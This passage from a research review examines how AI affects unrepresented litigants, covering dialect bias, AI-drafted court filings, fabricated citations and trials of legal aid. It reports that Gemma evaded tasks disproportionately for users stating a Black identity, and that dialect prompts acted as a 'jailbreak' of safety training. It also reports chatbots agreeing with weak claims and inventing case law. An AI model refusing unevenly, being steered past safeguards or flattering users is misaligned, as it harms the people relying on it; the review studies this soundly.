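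The cause of the differences is also uncertain. Some people may have stated their identity outright, and people of different ages or backgrounds may have discussed different subjects. A conversation about politics could influence the next answer without any inference about the user. The researchers accounted for whether a conversation was unguided, about values or about something controversial, but not for its exact subject. The experiment shows that earlier text can change the answer to an identical question, but not which features of that text are responsible.

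### Dialect in screening and in advice

Many studies of dialect show a model the same message in two varieties of English and compare how it judges the speaker, a method linguists call matched guise. The best-known example is a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises. Models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kearney and colleagues, models also recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English.

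Recent work finds that the problem has persisted and extends to other language varieties. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin in judgments related to housing, and found biases linked to both race and the prestige of the variety. The biases appeared in the probabilities the models assigned to possible words, so someone who checked only the finished text could miss them.

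*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested which traits models associate with the writers of tweets that match in meaning but differ in dialect. Models showed more dialect bias when they saw both versions together than when they judged each alone. Further training reduced the average difference between dialects for tweets judged alone, but the improvement did not hold consistently in direct comparisons.

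These findings matter most for screening. When a legal aid office uses a model to compare and rank requests, the model makes the kind of side-by-side judgment in which the bias was worst. A chatbot that advises Tenant B does not have to rate Tenant B's character, so a negative association might affect its answer less.

Haq and Saldías directly tested how two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, reply to users. Each prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about gender, race, religion or politics. In some prompts, the user stated an identity, such as being a Black man. In others, the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

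Qwen never refused. Whether Gemma completed the sentence depended far more on stated identity than on dialect. Out of roughly 2,200 prompts in each condition, it evaded the task 630 times for users who said they were Black, 116 times for African American English, 95 times for standard English with no stated identity, and 16 times for Singlish. Haq and Saldías call the lower numbers for dialect a "jailbreak", meaning that the dialect bypassed safety training. For African American English, the term fits only in comparison with a stated Black identity, since the dialect drew slightly more evasions than standard English with no stated identity.

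Most of these 1,743 failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than refusals on safety grounds. Only 38 were outright refusals. The researchers drafted the dialect instructions with a language model's help and packed them with recognisable features, so the instructions may not represent how speakers of these dialects write to a chatbot.

Dialect does not always change a model's advice. Kearney and colleagues mention earlier work in which models' recommendations of universities and places to live did not differ significantly between standard and African American English. Language did affect reliability in *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested medical chatbots that direct patients to the right level of care. In an Indian programme for respiratory illness, a chatbot built on the medical model MedGemma routed every English conversation correctly but was less reliable when users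 mixed Hindi with English, as many do on WhatsApp. This looks more like trouble processing a less familiar language variety than a judgment about the patient.

### Designs that separate the text from the user

To isolate the effect of the text itself, researchers need to damage a message without revealing much about its author, and extra spaces come close to doing that. In the study of patients' messages, extra spaces changed advice about managing at home by 6.4 points and typos changed it by 7.0, which suggests that typos can change an answer without any inference about the writer's schooling. The comparison is imperfect because Gourabathina and colleagues chose extra spaces partly to represent people who are less comfortable with technology.

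To isolate the effect of what a model infers about the user, a study must instead keep the text of the question fixed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' matched biographies do this most clearly, but they state the person's education. They therefore show how a model responds when it is told the person's education, but not whether it would infer that education from Tenant B's spelling.

A better experiment would vary style and stated background independently. Researchers could write one eviction question in both fluent and halting English, then attribute each version once to a law graduate and once to someone who left school at 14. The law graduate's halting message would supply the middle case in the formula, q(halting, educated). Haq and Saldías tested both dialect and stated identity, but no prompt combined a dialect with a statement about the user, so their results cannot supply that case.

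Even this design assumes that the stated background overrides what the style suggests. Kearney and colleagues describe earlier work that found signs of a "user model" in one version of Llama 2, meaning that its internal activity contained information about the user's age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers could avoid the assumption by changing that activity while keeping the message the same, which would show how much the model's inference about the user affects its answer.

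Newer models have more scope to make such inferences. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested how well systems including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could identify who or what wrote a text. Recognising an author's style is different from estimating their education, and neither necessarily changes the advice they receive. The tests of typos on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 do not settle whether such inferences change the advice, because they measured accuracy on exam-style questions and did not vary who was asking.

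Repeating the matched-biography test on current models would take little work. Each model would answer 1,000 science questions five times, once with each of four biographies and once without one, for a total of 5,000 short answers. Using eviction problems instead would take more work, since someone with legal training would have to write the problems and grade the answers, but it would show whether models are less likely to mention a defence to a tenant who seems uneducated.

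## Whether AI help changes results for people without lawyers

Even with good advice from a chatbot, a tenant facing eviction still has to file the right papers on time, turn up in court and persuade a judge. Court records show how cases have ended since AI came into wide use, but they rarely show who used it and never show how well a person could explain the problem without it.

### More people suing without lawyers

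The most complete records come from the US federal courts. Shah and Levy examined about 4.6 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. Pro se cases, in which a party has no lawyer, averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Their share of all cases rose from 11% to 16.8%. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed, so there is little sign that people replaced their lawyers with chatbots.

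The rise was concentrated in cases that people often brought without a lawyer even before AI, such as civil rights claims and foreclosures, and was almost absent in fields such as patents. Shah and Levy think AI has made it easier to write the documents that start a lawsuit, which is a large part of the work in civil rights and foreclosure cases but a small part in patent cases.

Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a pro se plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while those with a pro se defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Tenant B would be a defendant in a state court and, unlike a plaintiff, would have no choice about being in the case, so the federal figures describe people in a rather different position.

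AI may not be the only cause of the rise. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says nobody has shown that AI brought cases to court that would otherwise have stayed out. Consumer debt and defaults have also increased, he points out, and pro se filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, before there were chatbots to help. But the 2025 total is 79% above the earlier average, so economic hardship could explain the whole rise only if its effect were far stronger than it was after 2007.

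In Vermont, the link to AI is unusually direct. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, pro se filings in the state's federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the growth came from people asking the court to order the immigration agency to process long-delayed applications. Guides on Reddit told readers to draft the petition with Microsoft Copilot and file in Vermont, which had a reputation for speed. The guides had picked the legal theory and the court, so the petitioners had to articulate much less than Tenant B does.

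### How much of the writing comes from AI

Shah and Levy checked for AI-generated text in complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) by running a random sample of 200 from each year through Pangram, a commercial detector.

| Year of complaint | Share flagged as containing AI text |
|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% |

The 18% figure represents 36 documents, so sampling error alone could put the true share between about 13% and 24%. The sample also includes complaints written by lawyers, and the public archive it came from holds relatively few complaints by people without lawyers, so the figure is not an estimate of how many pro se litigants use AI.

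Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises using a detector at all. It cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English writers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shah and Levy's own check partly answers the concern about false flags, because Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. But the archive has so few pro se complaints that the check is weaker for people with limited English. The check also doesn't address paraphrasing, so the true share could be higher.

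State courts seem to have changed even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports that the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. San Francisco's share was also above a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). These figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara the share among self-represented litigants rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while the share among lawyers was about a third.

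The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. To calibrate their detectors, they used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, which almost certainly came from AI. They then estimated how many new complaints were more similar to those filings than to complaints from before ChatGPT. The Stanford estimates are therefore more credible than a detector's raw output, but they can't be compared directly with the federal 18%, which came from a different method.

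If 72% is roughly right, most people who start a lawsuit without a lawyer in Santa Clara now get help with the writing. The figure doesn't measure whether the help was any good. Dan Ho, one of the researchers, told the press that AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but that it could also produce unreliable arguments.

### What happened to the cases

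Shah and Levy compared how pro se cases ended before and after capable chatbots appeared. They counted only outcomes within 180 days of filing in both periods, because recent cases have had less time to finish.

| Outcome within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Pro se party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Pro se party won | under 1% | under 1% |

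The shares barely changed, but the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the people who settled presumably got money or another remedy that they would not have had without suing, although the records do not show the terms. Counting judgments also misses some successes. If the immigration agency processes an application soon after someone sues in Vermont, the applicant has what they wanted, but the court does not record a win.

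An opponent's use of AI could offset some of the benefit to people without lawyers, and activity has grown in cases with lawyers too. By mid-2025, the average number of entries in the court's log during a case's first 180 days had risen from 16.9 to 23.3 in pro se cases and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases with lawyers.

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* looks more closely at the complaints that seem to involve AI. It finds a similar rise across about 2.8 million federal filings, with pro se plaintiffs bringing 16.94% of cases after ChatGPT's release and 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. Cohen-Sasson then analysed the text of 12,842 pro se complaints about civil rights and various other federal statutes.

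The study looked for three features associated with AI prose rather than using a commercial detector: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged complaints whose average rank across the three was above roughly the 75th percentile. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so the relevant measure is the increase since then. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely instead of filling in a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points. The table compares freely written complaints that were filed after ChatGPT's release and whose cases have ended.

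| Outcome | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The third could easily be due to chance, because it compares about three wins in 47 judgments with 28 in 333. One more win for the flagged group would have erased it. These win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's "under 1%" because they exclude cases that ended without a judgment.

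The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40 in the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI supplies legal form more readily than the specific facts a claim needs. A federal judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint considers whether its facts make the claim plausible, and extra citations do not help with that. Missing facts are the same problem as Tenant B's missing letter.

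Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old from Minnesota, sued first without AI help and then with it. According to The Decoder, which drew on a *New York Times* report, he began with a handwritten complaint against his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge, which a federal court dismissed within a month because it had no jurisdiction. Three months later he sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude, this time with a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings. The court dismissed that case too, and no wording could have given it jurisdiction.

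Stronger claims can also suffer. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck out most of them and then ended her case, although the lawyer thought she would have recovered something with proper representation.

### Who files the complaints that look AI-written

Cohen-Sasson found little evidence that a few habitual litigants are now filing faster. Among the freely written complaints, 79.4% of the flagged ones came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. Shah and Levy also think repeat filers account for only a small part of the growth, based on a preliminary analysis of surnames.

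The new plaintiffs are not especially poor, as far as the records show. Courts waive the filing fee for people who declare they can't afford it. Plaintiffs had a waiver in 27.3% of flagged cases and 24.4% of other cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all filings by people without lawyers, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it.

A falling share doesn't mean that fewer poor people sued. Pro se plaintiffs filed 4,152 cases in an average quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it. Applying the waiver rates to those averages gives:

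With a waiver: 0.423 × 4,152 ≈ 1,756, rising to 0.359 × 6,423 ≈ 2,306

Without a waiver: 2,396, rising to 4,117

Filings with a waiver therefore grew by about 31%, and filings without one by about 72%. People with more money seem to have gained more access to court, but people with less money gained some too.

Neither study measures how articulate plaintiffs are or has data on their education or first language, and income doesn't necessarily show how well someone writes. The new filers' incomes are still relevant, because a tool that mainly reached people who could already pay the fee would do little to equalise access to the courts.

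### Why the outcomes do not show what AI did

Neither research team claims that using AI makes a case more likely to fail, and the 61.1% and 53.6% could have several other explanations.

People chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have had less experience, weaker claims or no lawyer willing to take them on. The flagged group contained more first-time plaintiffs, who may do worse however they write, and flagged complaints were about twice as common in some parts of the country as in others. The comparison of dismissal rates does not adjust for either difference.

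The flagged complaints are probably also newer, since flagging became more common throughout the period. If half of all cases were dismissed after six months and the other half settled after 18 months, dismissals would make up half of the finished cases filed three years ago but all of those filed one year ago. Among finished cases, newer complaints would therefore show more dismissals and earlier endings even if AI had no effect. Shah and Levy's 180-day limit guards against this. Cohen-Sasson compared all finished cases and acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending.

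AI also changes which cases get filed. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that drafting a complaint used to be hard enough to deter people with weak claims, and that a lawyer might have warned them off, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with them. Suppose 1,000 people would sue with or without AI, and AI raises the share who settle from 20% to 26%. Suppose it also leads another 1,000 people with weaker cases to sue, and 14% of them settle. The overall rate is (260 + 140) / 2,000 = 20%, the same as without AI, even though AI helped the first group and 140 people in the second settled. The stable outcomes in Shah and Levy's data could hide a benefit like this. They could equally mean that AI didn't change people's chances of settling and the new cases were as strong as the old ones.

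Errors in detecting AI distort the comparison further. Let s be the share of flagged complaints that really involved AI, and t the share of unflagged ones that did. If a is the dismissal rate for AI users and b the rate for everyone else, and the errors are random, then:

Observed difference = (s − t)(a − b)

With s = 0.8 and t = 0.3, an observed difference of 7.5 points would mean a true difference of 15. But the errors are probably not random. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft in their own words, or uses it only for research, is less likely to be flagged than someone who pastes the draft in whole. The study may therefore be comparing careless AI users with a mix of careful ones and people who used no AI. If articulate people are better at reworking a draft, their successes would be wrongly counted as those of people who used no AI.

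### Fabricated citations

AI can hurt a case by inventing legal authorities. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held just over 1,200 cases in April 2026, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By November it held more than 2,000, most of them involving people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). The database counts only fabrications that somebody caught, so it does not show how often they occur.

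Lawyers have received the largest penalties. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700, OPB reported. According to TechRound, courts have fined at least 24 people who represented themselves since mid-2023, including one in Illinois who had to pay $1,500.

Lawyers can look up a suspicious case in a commercial database. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people without lawyers usually have no access to these databases and often do not know that AI invents cases. But they may have the same duty to check as lawyers do. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that in New York, anyone who signs a court paper takes responsibility for it. It adds that there appears to be no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

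Lou and Shin think it plausible that vague questions in lay terms lead models to invent law more often, but they did not test this. If they are right, this would create an articulation gap with serious consequences.

### Evidence that AI writing help works

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from complaints about banks and other financial firms. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023, since revised) analysed more than a million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards them to the firms. People whose complaints appeared to be written with AI help were more likely to get relief.

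Selection is a concern here too, because people who think of using a chatbot may also keep better records. The researchers tried to reduce the problem with an instrumental variable, a source of variation in AI use that should be unrelated to the strength of a complaint. They acknowledge that this can't remove every hidden difference. They also ran controlled experiments, which supported the idea that AI makes complaints more likely to succeed by making them clearer and more persuasive. This makes a causal effect considerably more credible than in the court studies.

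The results from companies and courts are compatible, because better prose should help more with a complaint to a company than with a court case. A bank employee reading a complaint can offer a refund because the story is clear and the sum is small. A judge has to apply rules on jurisdiction and pleading, and the opposing party has every reason to point out what is missing. Tenant B might therefore gain more from AI when writing to the landlord about the heating than when answering the eviction claim.

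Shin and colleagues suggest that AI could give consumers more equal chances. That would require weaker writers to gain more than strong ones, which a higher success rate among AI users as a group doesn't show. The evidence on who gains most comes mainly from studies of work. Shah and Levy's review notes that the benefits of AI for writing, customer service and consulting often went mostly to less able workers. In one of the experiments they reviewed, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to a random half of 453 professionals doing writing tasks. The quality of their work rose and varied less from person to person.

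In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2025), Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton randomly offered writing help to nearly half a million people on an online job market. Employers hired those who got the offer 8% more often. This result is closer to a court case because somebody else made the decision. The tool improved the writing of people who already knew their own work history, and it did not have to identify which facts mattered.

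Advice may work differently from help with writing. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), which Shah and Levy name as an exception to the usual pattern, describes a trial in which Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results, while those who had been struggling did worse. The owners had to decide what to ask and which suggestions to follow, as a tenant does. The comparison is loose because the owners differed in business performance, which is not the same as articulation, but the trial is a good reason not to assume that a tool that evens out people's writing will also even out the results of their decisions.

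Some accounts from the courts are also encouraging. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, says she is seeing better-drafted pleadings as well as invented cases, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" in his discrimination suits against four universities, where he has partly defeated a motion to dismiss. His experience suggests that AI can help a capable person overcome a language barrier, but it doesn't show whether AI can help someone who does not know what a court needs to hear.

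### A study that could find an articulation gap in outcomes

None of these studies compares articulate and less articulate people who have the same case, so they don't show whether there is a gap in outcomes between the two groups. AI could be narrowing such a gap in court, widening it or leaving it unchanged, and the published totals would look much the same.

A direct test would vary both articulation and access to AI. Let Y be the share of people who get a good result, and let A and B stand for more and less articulate people. The effect of AI on the gap is:

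(Y_A with AI − Y_B with AI) − (Y_A without AI − Y_B without AI)

If AI raised group A's success from 50% to 60% and group B's from 40% to 55%, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 5, and the formula would give −5. A positive number would mean AI had widened the gap.

Toy-Cronin's mock court portal, in which lay people and lawyers wrote up the same dispute, could be adapted to test whether AI help changes results for people without lawyers. Researchers would first measure how well each participant explains an unrelated problem. Everyone would then learn about the same eviction from photographs, letters and a recorded phone call, because a written summary would give them wording to copy. A random half would have a chatbot to help them prepare their case. Retired judges would decide each case without knowing which participants had the chatbot.

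Such an experiment holds the facts constant but leaves out the fear and stakes of a real case. A court's self-help centre could run a version with real tenants by asking each to describe their problem, then randomly offering some of them an AI tool. The tenants' cases would differ, so a larger benefit for articulate tenants might reflect the kinds of case they bring. To account for this, lawyers would need to grade the strength of each case from the full file.

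Either version would need many participants. Suppose about half of them succeed and the two groups are equal in size. Detecting a 10-point average benefit from AI with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 800 people. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups' benefits takes about 3,100, because the researchers have to estimate four success rates instead of two. The court version would also have to follow cases beyond 180 days and record the terms of each settlement, because the records list a case as "settled" whether the tenant can stay or has two weeks to leave.

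## What trials of legal help and court reforms show

Researchers have run randomised trials of legal help in real courts, though the help came from lawyers, not chatbots. Courts and legal aid offices have also spent decades trying to stop poor articulation from deciding cases. Their measures leave different amounts of work to the litigant. When a judge reads a confused complaint generously, the litigant still has to write, file and argue it, while a lawyer who takes over the case does nearly all of that. Developers could build AI tools to do any of these jobs, so the results of human help can help predict which tools are worth having.

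### Generous reading of complaints

In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), a prisoner without a lawyer sued over his time in solitary confinement. The Supreme Court said that judges should hold complaints like his to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers". It applied the rule in *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007), in which a prisoner said officials had stopped his treatment for hepatitis C. The lower courts had dismissed his complaint because it described the resulting harm too vaguely, but the Supreme Court revived it.

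Generous reading helps with surface style and with facts that are stated but badly organised. If Tenant B told the court the "heats been out for weeks", a judge could treat that as a defence based on the apartment's condition. But the judge could not assume that Tenant B had given written notice, which the defence requires under the law in the example.

The benefit also depends on which judge reads the filing. Most chief judges in the Federal Judicial Center's survey said they read such filings generously, but this is self-reported. *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (Mitchell Levy, 2018; not the Levy of Shah and Levy) describes a judge who disagreed, Richard Posner. He resigned from the federal appeals court in Chicago in 2017, partly because he thought his colleagues treated people without lawyers unfairly.

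### Forms, guides and help from court staff

In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man jailed for not paying child support, although the trial court had never established whether he could afford to. The justices held that the state did not have to give him a lawyer, but that it needed some other way to determine fairly whether he could pay. For example, it could tell him that his ability to pay was the critical issue and give him a form to collect the relevant information.

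A form like that can recover facts that generous reading cannot, because people may fill in a box even if they don't know the answer matters. An eviction form with the question "Did you tell your landlord about the problem in writing, and when?" would prompt Tenant B to mention the letter.

Court staff think highly of this kind of help. When the Federal Judicial Center asked clerks' offices which measures worked best for pro se litigants outside prison, forms, instructions and handbooks received 48 mentions from 66 offices, and no other answer received more than 13. Levy checked whether case outcomes supported this view by comparing federal districts that used a measure with districts that did not. The table shows the share of judgments that went to the plaintiff in cases filed between 2008 and 2010. A higher share is better for pro se plaintiffs and worse for pro se defendants.

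| Measure | Pro se plaintiff: with measure | Without | Pro se defendant: with measure | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic filing | 3% | 3% | 82% | 79% |
| Online access to the case file | 3% | 4% | 82% | 79% |
| Direct contact with a court law clerk | 3% | 3% | 82% | 80% |
| Public information about programmes | 3% | 3% | 81% | 80% |
| Mediation | 4% | 3% | 82% | 80% |

None of the measures made a visible difference, and combining them didn't seem to help either. Pro se plaintiffs won 3% of judgments in districts with none of the measures and 2% in districts with five.

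Panels of volunteer lawyers looked a little more promising. Plaintiffs representing themselves won 5% of judgments in districts that had a panel for them, and 3% elsewhere. But plaintiffs who already had lawyers also won more often in the districts with panels (53% versus 44%), so stronger cases or more sympathetic judges may explain the difference.

Levy also examined a much larger reform. In May 2001 the federal court for the Eastern District of New York put a magistrate judge in charge of a new office for pro se cases. Its staff answered procedural questions, handed out forms and proposed early orders to the assigned judge, and the magistrate judge managed every case that survived the first screening. Using 7,747 cases, Levy compared pro se plaintiffs' results in this district and New York's three other federal districts before and after the change. After adjusting for district and year,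 he estimated the reform's effect on plaintiffs' results at 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.51.

Levy interprets these numbers as percentage points, which would rule out any meaningful benefit. But they come from a logistic regression, whose coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds. To convert the ends of the interval into multiples of the odds:

e^(−0.43) ≈ 0.65 and e^(0.51) ≈ 1.67

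The simplest version of the regression implies that pro se plaintiffs would win roughly 7% of the time without the reform. From that baseline, the reform could have changed their win rate to anywhere between 5% and 11%. The study therefore found no evidence of a benefit, but its results don't rule out a fairly large one.

Win rates also don't reflect any improvement in settlements, although Levy argues that settlements should roughly follow each side's chances at trial. The survey answers are crude too, because "direct contact" with a clerk might mean a formal exchange of letters in one district and long conversations in another.

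Better materials might do more than the handbooks of 2010. In *Self-Help, Reimagined* (2017), Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica argue that most guides focus on teaching the law, while many people also need help with obstacles such as shame, fear and the difficulty of carrying out a plan. This argument about design still needs to be tested in trials that follow people to the end of their cases.

### Judges and court staff who ask questions

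A person who asks questions can find missing facts that a form's designer did not anticipate. The referee in the brass bed case did this, but not every judge does. In *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (2022), Carpenter, Shanahan, Steinberg and Mark observed protective order hearings and found that judges often controlled the questioning but explained little about the law or procedure.

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports that in the Northeast Housing Court in Massachusetts, almost no eviction case reached the judge until both sides had met with a court employee called a Housing Specialist. The court called these meetings mediation, but the specialists did far more than ordinary mediators. They answered questions about law and procedure, investigated the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If the parties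 still disagreed, the judge usually pressed them to settle. Of the 137 cases in the study that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence.

In such a court, tenants depend much less on their own ability to present a case. It is harder to establish whether they get better results, because the study did not randomly assign tenants to courts with or without specialists. The trials of help from lawyers provide some indirect evidence.

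### Trials that assign lawyers at random

Legal aid offices usually have more eligible applicants than their lawyers can take on, so an office can choose at random whom to offer a lawyer. Those who receive an offer should then be similar, on average, to those who don't. This avoids the selection problem that makes court records hard to interpret.

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial in Manhattan's Housing Court in 1993 and 1994. A paralegal approached tenants queuing to respond to claims for unpaid rent. The researchers assigned 134 to receive a volunteer lawyer and another 134 to continue without one. The volunteers, from 17 law firms, were not housing specialists, but legal aid staff trained them and worked with them on each case.

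The court gave judgment against about 32% of the tenants in the first group and 52% of those in the second. Having a lawyer probably made a bigger difference than this, because only 56% of the first group actually got one and 4% of the second group found their own. Dividing the difference in results by the difference in representation gives an estimate for the tenants who had a lawyer because of the trial:

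(0.52 − 0.32) / (0.56 − 0.04) ≈ 0.38

That estimate assumes that the trial did not help tenants in the first group who never got a lawyer. Some of them may have received advice or help from a paralegal, so 38 points may be too high.

The original plan was to provide a lawyer for complex cases and a paralegal or a single session of advice for simpler ones. The legal aid staff gave up on this plan during the trial because they found it impossible to tell which cases needed a lawyer.

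The Massachusetts Housing Court trial compared full representation with brief help from a lawyer at the courthouse. All 184 households had already met the legal aid office's staff or attended a clinic on eviction law, where those with a court case got help filling out their forms. The trial then randomly assigned households to be offered their own lawyer from the office or referred to a "lawyer for the day" at the courthouse. The lawyer for the day typically talked to a tenant in the hallway for 10 to 25 minutes, then helped with negotiation and mediation but didn't appear before the judge. Households offered their own lawyer received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average, compared with an estimated 1.7 hours for those referred to the lawyer for the day. The extra time had no detectable effect on whether households kept their homes, how much rent they saved or how long they had to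 move out.

A companion trial in a Massachusetts District Court, which had no such programme, produced a very different result. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) found that about two thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about a third of those not offered it. Nearly everyone in the second group had no help beyond a clinic of two to three hours, and the help it gave with court forms did not come close to replacing a lawyer.

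In *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers*, Greiner, Degnan and colleagues (2021) followed 311 low-income people in Philadelphia who wanted a divorce. A legal aid organisation tried to find a volunteer lawyer for some of them. It referred the others to existing self-help or low-cost services and offered to answer questions by telephone (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018, *Trapped in Marriage*).

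| Trial | Number of people or households | Alternative to a lawyer of one's own | Good result with offer of a lawyer | Good result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, eviction | 268 | No organised help | 68% had no judgment against them | 48% |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | 184 | Clinic or meeting, and lawyer for the day | 33% kept their homes | 34% |
| Massachusetts District Court | 129 | Clinic with help on forms | 66% kept their homes | 38% |
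| Philadelphia, divorce | 311 | Self-help and telephone questions | 46% were divorced within three years | 9% |

In a fifth trial, an offer of legal help may have left some people worse off. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied people in Massachusetts who were appealing decisions about unemployment benefits. Law students at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, who had a good reputation for this work, offered to represent some of them. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether people won, but it delayed their cases by about two weeks. Roughly a third of the bureau's clients had wrongly lost their benefits and would eventually win them back, so for many of them the offer probably only delayed their money.

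### Why the trials disagree

The difference between the two Massachusetts eviction trials is unlikely to be due to chance. Offering tenants a lawyer raised the share who kept their homes by 28 percentage points in the District Court and lowered it by one point in the Housing Court. The 29-point gap between these effects has a standard error of about 11 points, calculated from the percentages and sample sizes. If the true effects were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

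The alternative to full representation was better in the Housing Court, but by less than the programme's name suggests, because only about 56% of the tenants who could have used a lawyer for the day did so. The rest negotiated for themselves, using whatever they had learned beforehand.

Greiner and colleagues suggest two explanations for the Housing Court result. The hopeful one is that the clinic, the brief legal help and the Housing Specialists together gave tenants everything their own lawyer could have. The other is that lawyers could have done more but didn't. The Housing Court lawyers avoided confrontation and filed only 0.18 motions per case before judgment, while tenants offered representation in the District Court filed an average of 1.4.

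An older experiment, described by Greiner and colleagues, supports the second reading. Stapleton and Teitelbaum randomly offered lawyers to children accused of offences in two American cities. In one city the offer reduced findings of delinquency from 56% to 40%. In the other it had no discernible effect, and Stapleton and Teitelbaum concluded that the informal, judge-centred proceedings there discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights. A court that takes on most of the work of presenting a case for unrepresented people may also make it harder for anyone to argue on their behalf.

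The results for tenants without full representation suggest the same conclusion. These tenants kept their homes in 34% of cases in the Housing Court and 38% in the District Court. If the Housing Court's methods had helped unrepresented tenants as much as good lawyers do, they should have done noticeably better than tenants in an ordinary court. The comparison is rough because the cases differed. Landlords had lawyers in 90% of District Court cases and about 60% of Housing Court cases, which should have made it harder for the District Court tenants to keep their homes.

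The choice of cases may also explain much of the difference in results. The District Court's legal aid office entered tenants in the trial only if it thought a lawyer could turn a loss into a win. The Housing Court's office did not screen cases this way. Greiner and colleagues doubt that screening explains the absence of any effect there, since an unscreened group should still contain some cases that a lawyer could turn around. But the Housing Court trial was too small to detect a diluted benefit. If a lawyer could turn around a third of its cases, and helped in those as much as in the District Court, the average benefit would be about 9 points. The percentages and sample sizes alone are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 13. The researchers' statistical models give a narrower range, from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 7, which would just exclude a 9-point benefit.

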